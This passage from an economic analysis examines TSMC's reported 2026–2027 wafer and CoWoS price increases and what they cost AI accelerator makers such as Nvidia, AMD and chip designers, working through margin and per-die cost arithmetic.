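Competitors were not undercutting TSMC. ASE, the largest independent packaging company, had raised its quotes, including those for CoWoS, by more than 20% by July, according to TrendForce's *ASE Reportedly Raises Advanced Packaging Quotes by More Than 20%* (2026). On his October earnings call, Wei acknowledged that rival packaging methods were competitive but said CoWoS remained customers' first choice. He said only TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a chipmaking machine can pattern in one exposure. These packages measure about 4,300 square millimetres,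 and TSMC is developing versions nine and fourteen times the single-exposure area.

### The November notices and credit limits

The highest percentages were reported in November, for TSMC and other foundries together. Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices from these foundries of wafer prices 10% to more than 20% higher from the first quarter of 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year*, which did not break down the increases by foundry. It also cited TrendForce's forecast of 5–20% for the whole industry, with the steepest increases on 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size that foundries use for many power chips. TSMC makes its advanced chips only on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers.

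The November reports therefore don't imply a 20% price increase for AI accelerator wafers. The table separates claims about TSMC from claims about the industry.

| Original source | Applies to | Increase | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Daily News, July (TrendForce) | TSMC, mature nodes | Single digits | January 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, July (Reuters; Seo) | TSMC, advanced nodes | 5–10%, plus 10–15% on extra high-performance orders | Early 2027 |
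| Nikkei Asia, July (Reuters) | TSMC, 12, 16 and 28 nm | Up to 10% | Early 2027 |
| DigiTimes, September (黃) | TSMC, overall | 3–6%, more at N2 and N3 | January 2027 |
| Commercial Times, October (IT之家) | TSMC, CoWoS | 10–20% | Not given |
| Notices to designers, November (TechSpot) | TSMC and other foundries | 10% to over 20% | First quarter of 2027 |
| TrendForce forecast, November (TechSpot) | All foundries | 5–20% | 2027 |

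TechSpot also relayed a report by MyDrivers (Kuai Keji in Chinese) that TSMC had begun setting a credit limit for each customer. TSMC reportedly starts with the customer's balance sheet, considers past defaults, market position and business outlook, and estimates how much TSMC could lose. The customer must pay in cash for any part of an order above the limit. TSMC also considers each customer's progress in building its data centres when it allocates capacity.

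This account relies on anonymous industry sources at a single outlet, so it is weaker evidence than the price reports. If accurate, the reported terms would discourage the double-booking that TSMC faced in 2021, which is more likely among companies with no data centre ready for their chips. The cash requirement would raise the cost of ordering too much, while the surcharge penalises customers that commit to too little. Both would favour large, well-financed customers over start-ups.

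### How TSMC explains its prices

TSMC's spokesperson told Reuters in July that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic", the phrase its executives had used in 2021. On the earnings call that month, Wei contrasted TSMC with memory makers, whose prices had risen four- or fivefold. He said TSMC wanted a reasonable profit that would let it grow with its customers. In October he said that prices vary by site and technology, which is consistent with the premium for wafers made in Arizona.

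On its earnings calls, TSMC lists six factors that determine its profitability: the development and launch of leading-edge technology, pricing, capacity utilisation, cost reduction, the mix of technologies it sells, and the exchange rate. It does not say how much of its margin comes from pricing. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that the Arizona expansion and the start of N2 production would reduce profitability. By then TSMC had added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona and raised its capital budget for 2026 to as much as $64 billion.

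The planned increases would cover roughly a tenth to a sixth of TSMC's capital budget. Culpium estimated the company's 2026 revenue at more than $160 billion, about 85% of it from wafers, so an average wafer price increase of 4.5–7.5% would bring in roughly $6–10 billion a year.

Culpium's sources described a different motive. They said that since early 2026 managers had been telling TSMC's sales staff to find ways to charge more, because memory makers were earning so much from the shortage. The sources said staff were told to justify the increases by the value of TSMC's technology. Costs are also a poor explanation for some of the increases. TSMC has made 7 nm chips since 2018 and writes off most equipment over about five years, so those production lines should be getting cheaper to run. An extra wafer also doesn't normally cost 10–15% more to make than one ordered in advance, so the surcharge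 looks more like a price for scarce capacity.

### What Intel and Samsung can offer

TSMC's customers had limited alternatives in 2026, which weakened their bargaining power. DIGITIMES's *從漲價信到AI戰局定價權 轉單傳言對台積電僅是「小打小鬧」* (2026) mentioned rumours that Google might move some production of its TPU accelerators to Intel and that Samsung would make some AMD products, but described these orders as minor for TSMC. J.P. Morgan's analysts also thought Intel would gain little from higher TSMC prices, because they expected A16 and A14 to keep TSMC ahead.

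Sohail suggested Samsung's 2 nm process as an alternative, but Samsung was raising prices too. In late 2025, as orders grew, it notified customers of an increase on its 5 and 4 nm processes, according to SMM's *TSMC and Samsung Have Raised Prices for Wafer Toll Processing* (2026). A designer that changes foundry also has to adapt its chip to the new process and test it again, which can take a year or more. Higher prices at TSMC may also lead its rivals to charge more. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, described a discussion of whether Intel could now raise its own prices.

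Intel and Samsung could still help customers who would otherwise wait for capacity, and a credible second supplier would strengthen a large buyer's position in the next round of talks. But neither was likely to force TSMC to cut prices in the near term.

### Gross margin, 2021–2026

TSMC's gross margin rose from 51.6% in 2021 to 59.6% in 2022. It was 56.1% in 2024 and 59.9% in 2025, so three more years of price increases left it almost unchanged from 2022. Price increases that only covered higher costs would have had a similar effect, keeping the margin roughly level or lowering it slightly.

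TSMC's gross margin rose sharply in 2026, reaching 66.2% in the first quarter, 67.7% in the second and 66.4% in the third. TSMC credits cost improvements and high utilisation. High utilisation lowers the cost per wafer because much of that cost is equipment depreciation, which is the same whether the equipment runs or stands idle.

Price increases can account for only part of the rise in gross margin. If costs stay the same, raising prices by a fraction *p* changes a gross margin of *g* to 1 − (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 + *p*). Starting from 59.9%, a 3% increase gives a margin of 61.1%, and a 10% increase gives 63.5%. The increases reported for 2026 would explain between one and four of the roughly seven points gained. TSMC would have had to raise its average price by about 21% to produce the whole gain, far more than anyone reported.

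TSMC made this gain despite new costs. It says N2 lowers its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points and overseas plants lower it by another 2–3. If both applied in full in the third quarter, the margin would have been 71–73% without them. These costs are large, but TSMC was more than recovering them before the 2027 increases. Average price increases of 4.5–7.5% would raise a 66.4% margin by a further 1.4–2.3 points if costs did not change.

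The third-quarter margin is weak evidence for or against Culpium's report that increases had begun by mid-2026. It fell by 1.3 points, but growing N2 production could have lowered it enough to hide the effect of higher prices. Culpium's estimate that a 5% rise in the second half would add at least two points to the full-year margin looks too high. Such a rise would bring in around $3.5 billion, about 2% of annual revenue, but would add only about 0.7 points to a margin in the mid-60s.

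TSMC also seems to have raised prices less than it could have. Its customers had few alternatives and some had stopped negotiating, yet the reported base increases were at most 10%. Memory makers, by comparison, raised prices by 65–90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Culpium. Restraint may be in TSMC's own interest, because smaller increases give customers less reason to pay for a second supplier.

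### Revenue per wafer

Revenue per wafer has risen much faster than reported prices. TSMC counts its shipments in 12-inch equivalents, with an 8-inch wafer counting as about 0.44 of a wafer based on its area. In 2021 it earned about NT$99,100 in wafer revenue per 12-inch equivalent, or roughly $3,500 at that year's exchange rate.

TSMC has not yet published full-year results for 2026, so any figure for its revenue per wafer is a rough estimate. Culpium's forecast implies about $136 billion in wafer revenue for the year. If TSMC ships 15 to 18 million wafers, compared with 15.25 million in 2022, it will earn about $7,600–9,100 per wafer, or 2.1 to 2.6 times as much as in 2021.

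The price increases reported for advanced nodes from 2022 to 2026 compound to only about 25–50%. Most of the remaining growth comes from product mix. Mature nodes fell from half of wafer revenue in 2021 to about 23% in the second quarter of 2026 as customers bought more N5 and N3 wafers, which cost several times as much.

Dividing total revenue by wafers shipped distorts the figure further, because total revenue includes packaging. Culpium forecasts that about $24 billion of TSMC's 2026 revenue will come from packaging, masks and other services. Including that revenue would add $1,300–1,600 per wafer, and the figure would rise whenever TSMC sold more CoWoS, even at unchanged prices.

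## What the increases cost makers of AI accelerators

At the top of the reported ranges, TSMC's wafer and packaging increases for 2027 would add about $330 to the cost of making an accelerator like Nvidia's B200. The B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000–40,000, so Nvidia could absorb the whole amount and lose roughly one percentage point of gross margin. Designers of cheaper chips have much less room to absorb increases. For Nvidia and its customers, memory prices and the shortage of capacity have mattered more than TSMC's prices.

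### From a wafer to a working die

The cost of a die depends first on how many fit on a wafer. A common approximation is

πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, typical of a large AI processor, the terms come to 88.4 and 23.6, so the wafer holds 64 whole dies.

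If 70% of those dies work and the wafer costs $18,000, each working die costs about $400. A 10% rise in the wafer price adds $40 per die, or $80 for an accelerator with two dies. The table repeats the calculation for newer nodes, using wafer prices reported in 2024 and 2025. The yields and the 800 mm² die size used in every row are assumptions.

| Node | Wafer price | Yield | Cost per working die | Added by a 10% rise, two dies |
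|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | $18,000 | 70% | $400 | $80 |
| N3, lower price | $20,000 | 70% | $450 | $90 |
| N3, higher price | $27,000 | 70% | $600 | $120 |
| N2 | $30,000 | 70% | $670 | $130 |
| N2, lower yield | $30,000 | 50% | $940 | $190 |

Moving to a newer node raises a designer's costs far more than a 10% price increase on the same node. At the same yield, two N2 dies cost about $540 more than two N4 dies, although the newer chips are also denser and more efficient. Yield affects costs about as much as TSMC's prices do. A fall in yield from 70% to 50% raises the cost of a working die by 40%.

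### Packaging and memory

The processor dies are a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI, a research group, modelled the cost of the whole module (the packaged chip with its power supply and circuit board) in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The figures below for packaging, packaging losses and logic dies come from that study. The memory figure is the B200's 192 GB of HBM multiplied by Epoch's central price of $15 per GB, and the last row is the rest of the module's cost.

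| Component | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power supply, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 |

Epoch AI assumed a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield of 40–70%, most likely 60%. At $17,000 and 60%, the dies-per-wafer calculation gives $885 for two dies, close to the $900 in the table. Tom's Hardware reported a similar earlier estimate, about $6,000 per B200, by an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James. Both are outside estimates, and Nvidia's actual contract prices could differ.

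A 20% increase in CoWoS prices would add $220 to the cost of each B200, and a 10% increase would add $110. A 10% increase in wafer prices would add $90 for the two dies in each finished B200, plus the added cost of dies lost in packaging, because Nvidia cannot recover the processors or memory from a package that fails its final test. Epoch put the packaging yield between 65% and 95%. At 80%, Nvidia has to buy 1.25 sets of dies for every good accelerator, which raises the $90 to about $110. A 20% CoWoS increase and a 10% wafer increase would together add $330, or about 5% of the unit cost.

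Better packaging yields could more than make up for that. If the yield rose from 80% to 90%, Nvidia would save about $530 per B200 on lost dies and memory.

Memory prices have a much larger effect. A 10% rise in the price of HBM adds about $360 to a B200 after packaging losses, slightly more than the wafer and CoWoS increases combined. The 65–90% rise that Culpium reported for early 2026 covers memory in general, and HBM prices may have risen by less because each large buyer negotiates its own contract. A 65% rise in HBM prices would have added $1,900 per B200 before packaging losses.

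The B200 is fairly typical in this respect. Epoch AI estimated that memory's share of component spending on all the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share for logic dies stayed at 13–14%, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%, even though CoWoS prices reportedly rose by 10–20% in 2025. Total spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

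At the late-2025 cost shares, a 10% wafer increase and a 20% CoWoS increase would raise component costs across these four companies by 4.3%. Epoch's estimates of these shares are uncertain, but even at the upper ends of its widest ranges (19% for logic and 22% for packaging), costs would rise by 6.3%.

### The effect on gross margin

Suppose a chip sells for *P* and costs *C* to make, so that its gross margin *m* is 1 − *C*/*P*. One component makes up a share *s* of the cost, and its price rises by a fraction *r*. The unit cost becomes *C*(1 + *rs*). If the selling price stays the same, the margin falls by *rsC*/*P*, and since *C*/*P* equals 1 − *m*,

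points of margin lost = *r* × *s* × (1 − *m*) × 100

If a company has a 75% margin and wafers make up 15% of its costs, a 10% increase in wafer prices lowers its margin by about 0.4 points. A 20% increase in CoWoS prices, at 17% of costs, lowers it by another 0.9 points. These figures probably overstate the effect on Nvidia, which sells most of its accelerators inside larger systems. Those systems combine processors, memory and networking parts with different cost structures (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). TSMC's share of Nvidia's total costs is therefore likely to be smaller than its share of the cost of a B200.

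The same formula gives a much larger loss for a typical chip designer: about 4.5 percentage points with a 45% margin, wafers at 55% of costs and a 15% increase in wafer prices. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that Taiwanese designers could lose 4–5 points if they cannot pass on the 2027 foundry increases. The reported loss is therefore plausible, but the match does not confirm the inputs, since a 20% increase at a company with a 55% margin and wafers at half its costs would produce the same loss.

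If a designer raises its selling price by exactly the extra cost, it earns the same dollar profit per chip, but its margin falls because the price is higher. To keep the same margin, it has to raise the selling price by *r* × *s*. If wafer prices rise 10% and wafers make up 15% of the chip's cost, the selling price has to rise 1.5%, which is about four times the extra cost at a 75% margin.

### Who can pass the cost on

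Nvidia's margins show little sign of damage from TSMC's increases up to late 2026. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. It expects a drop to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises the filing. Management called that quarter the low point on the November earnings call and forecast 72–73% for fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027, according to the abridged translation in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

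Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November, announced the lower target in August. He said Nvidia had decided to "rip the band-aid off" after absorbing cost increases (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes the decline to the sharp rise in memory prices.

The arithmetic supports Morningstar's view. If Nvidia's selling prices stayed the same, a fall in margin from 75% to 71.5% would mean its costs had risen by 14%. TSMC's increases for 2027 come too late to explain much of that rise, because the chips Nvidia sells by January are mostly made from wafers it bought earlier. Even the 15% increase reported as likely for N3 in the second half of 2026 would raise Nvidia's costs by less than 3%, assuming a cost structure like the B200's.

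Nvidia does not intend to absorb all of its higher costs. These costs led it to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). On the November call, management said it was confident in its pricing but might adjust to competition. Nvidia's margin forecast of 72–73% implies that it expects to recover only part of the higher costs, even though customers are waiting for its products.

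AMD is more exposed to cost increases than Nvidia. Its gross margin was 47% in early 2024. At that level, a 5% rise in the cost of an accelerator lowers the margin by about 2.7 percentage points if the price stays the same, roughly twice the drop at Nvidia's 75%. AMD also has to price its accelerators against Nvidia's, so it can raise prices more easily if Nvidia does too.

Broadcom and the Taiwanese companies Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC) help cloud companies design their own chips. The effect of higher foundry prices on these design companies depends on whether their contracts let them pass the increase on to customers. A hypothetical custom chip sells for $100 and costs the design company $75, of which $60 goes to TSMC. If TSMC raises its prices by 10%, the chip costs $6 more. If the design company absorbs the increase, its margin falls from 25% to 19%. If the customer pays the extra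 $6, the design company still earns $25, but its margin falls to 23.6%.

Alchip and GUC both have full project pipelines, according to TechSpot. Alchip expects a new project for a US customer to bring in about $1 billion in 2027, alongside growing shipments of a 3 nm AI accelerator. Investors expect GUC to earn more from processors for Google, Microsoft and Tesla. A cloud company that has already commissioned a chip will probably accept a moderate increase rather than delay the project by changing foundry.

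Makers of low-end chips are in the weakest position, because their customers resist higher prices most. Taiwanese designers told the newspapers that they could not absorb the full increase. If customers refuse to share it, some are prepared to drop products or leave markets and move their wafer allocations to custom processors and power-management chips. The designers are trying to agree on new prices before April 2027, since the higher foundry costs should reach their shipments in March or April.

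### Price or capacity

The CoWoS report in October led some investors to expect a squeeze on AI chipmakers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *TSMC Plans Up to 20% CoWoS Price Hike, Squeezing AI Chip Makers* (2026) called the price increase a "margin event" and concluded that "either cloud customers pay more or chip maker margins compress", which is true of any cost increase. The article did not estimate the added cost, which is $220 for a B200, less than 1% of its selling price.

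Nvidia loses far more when it cannot get an accelerator made than when it pays TSMC's higher prices for one. At a selling price of $35,000 and a cost of $6,400, each B200 earns Nvidia a gross profit of $28,600. The extra $330 from TSMC's increases is 1.2% of that profit. Paying the increases would therefore raise Nvidia's total gross profit if it gave the company just over 1% more accelerators to sell. Analysts expect CoWoS capacity to grow far more than that in 2027, by 50%.

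Nvidia's behaviour suggests that it sees supply as the main limit on its growth. In August it forecast revenue growth of 70% for fiscal 2028 and called that figure supply-constrained, according to Morningstar. It raised the forecast to 75% in November, partly because suppliers had promised more. Its supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia also has to ration its products. It says it charges all customers the same prices and first supplies those whose data centres and financing are ready.

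The two explanations overlap, because TSMC can charge more when capacity is scarce, as it is now, and part of the extra revenue pays for new plants. Paying the higher price doesn't guarantee a designer more wafers, since its competitors pay it too. The increases also squeeze companies with low margins. A designer whose gross margin falls from 45% to 40.5% loses a tenth of its gross profit, and it may be competing for the same wafers as AI companies that would hardly notice the increase.

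### What buyers of computing pay

A cloud company that buys a B200 for $35,000 would pay about 1% more if Nvidia passed on only the $330. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep the same percentage margin on the chip, the buyer would pay about 5% more, or $1,800. Over four years of continuous use, the $330 would add about one cent per hour and the $1,800 about five cents, before financing costs.

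Rental prices have risen by much more than that. On the November call, Nvidia said that the price of renting a B300, a later version of the B200, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Customers renewing multi-year contracts for the older Hopper generation were paying up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网. TSMC's increases cannot explain the higher Hopper renewal prices, because the cloud companies had bought those chips years earlier at the old prices. The higher rents reflect a shortage of computing capacity and mostly benefit whoever already owns the hardware.

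Prices for users of AI services have fallen over the same period. Nvidia said the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually charge, had dropped by nearly 60% since May. More efficient models and software can lower the cost of each token even while an hour on the hardware becomes more expensive. A 1–5% increase in the price of an accelerator would be hard to notice against changes of that size.

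A 1% rise in all of Nvidia's prices would be small relative to its buyers' budgets. Nvidia's August forecast implied revenue of nearly $700 billion in fiscal 2028, so the rise would cost customers about $7 billion. The five largest cloud companies expected to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027, up from nearly $800 billion in 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Even if those five paid the entire $7 billion, it would be about 0.5% of their investment.

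If TSMC raised both wafer and CoWoS prices by 10% a year for four years, the cost of making a B200 would rise by about $1,000, or 3% of a $35,000 selling price.
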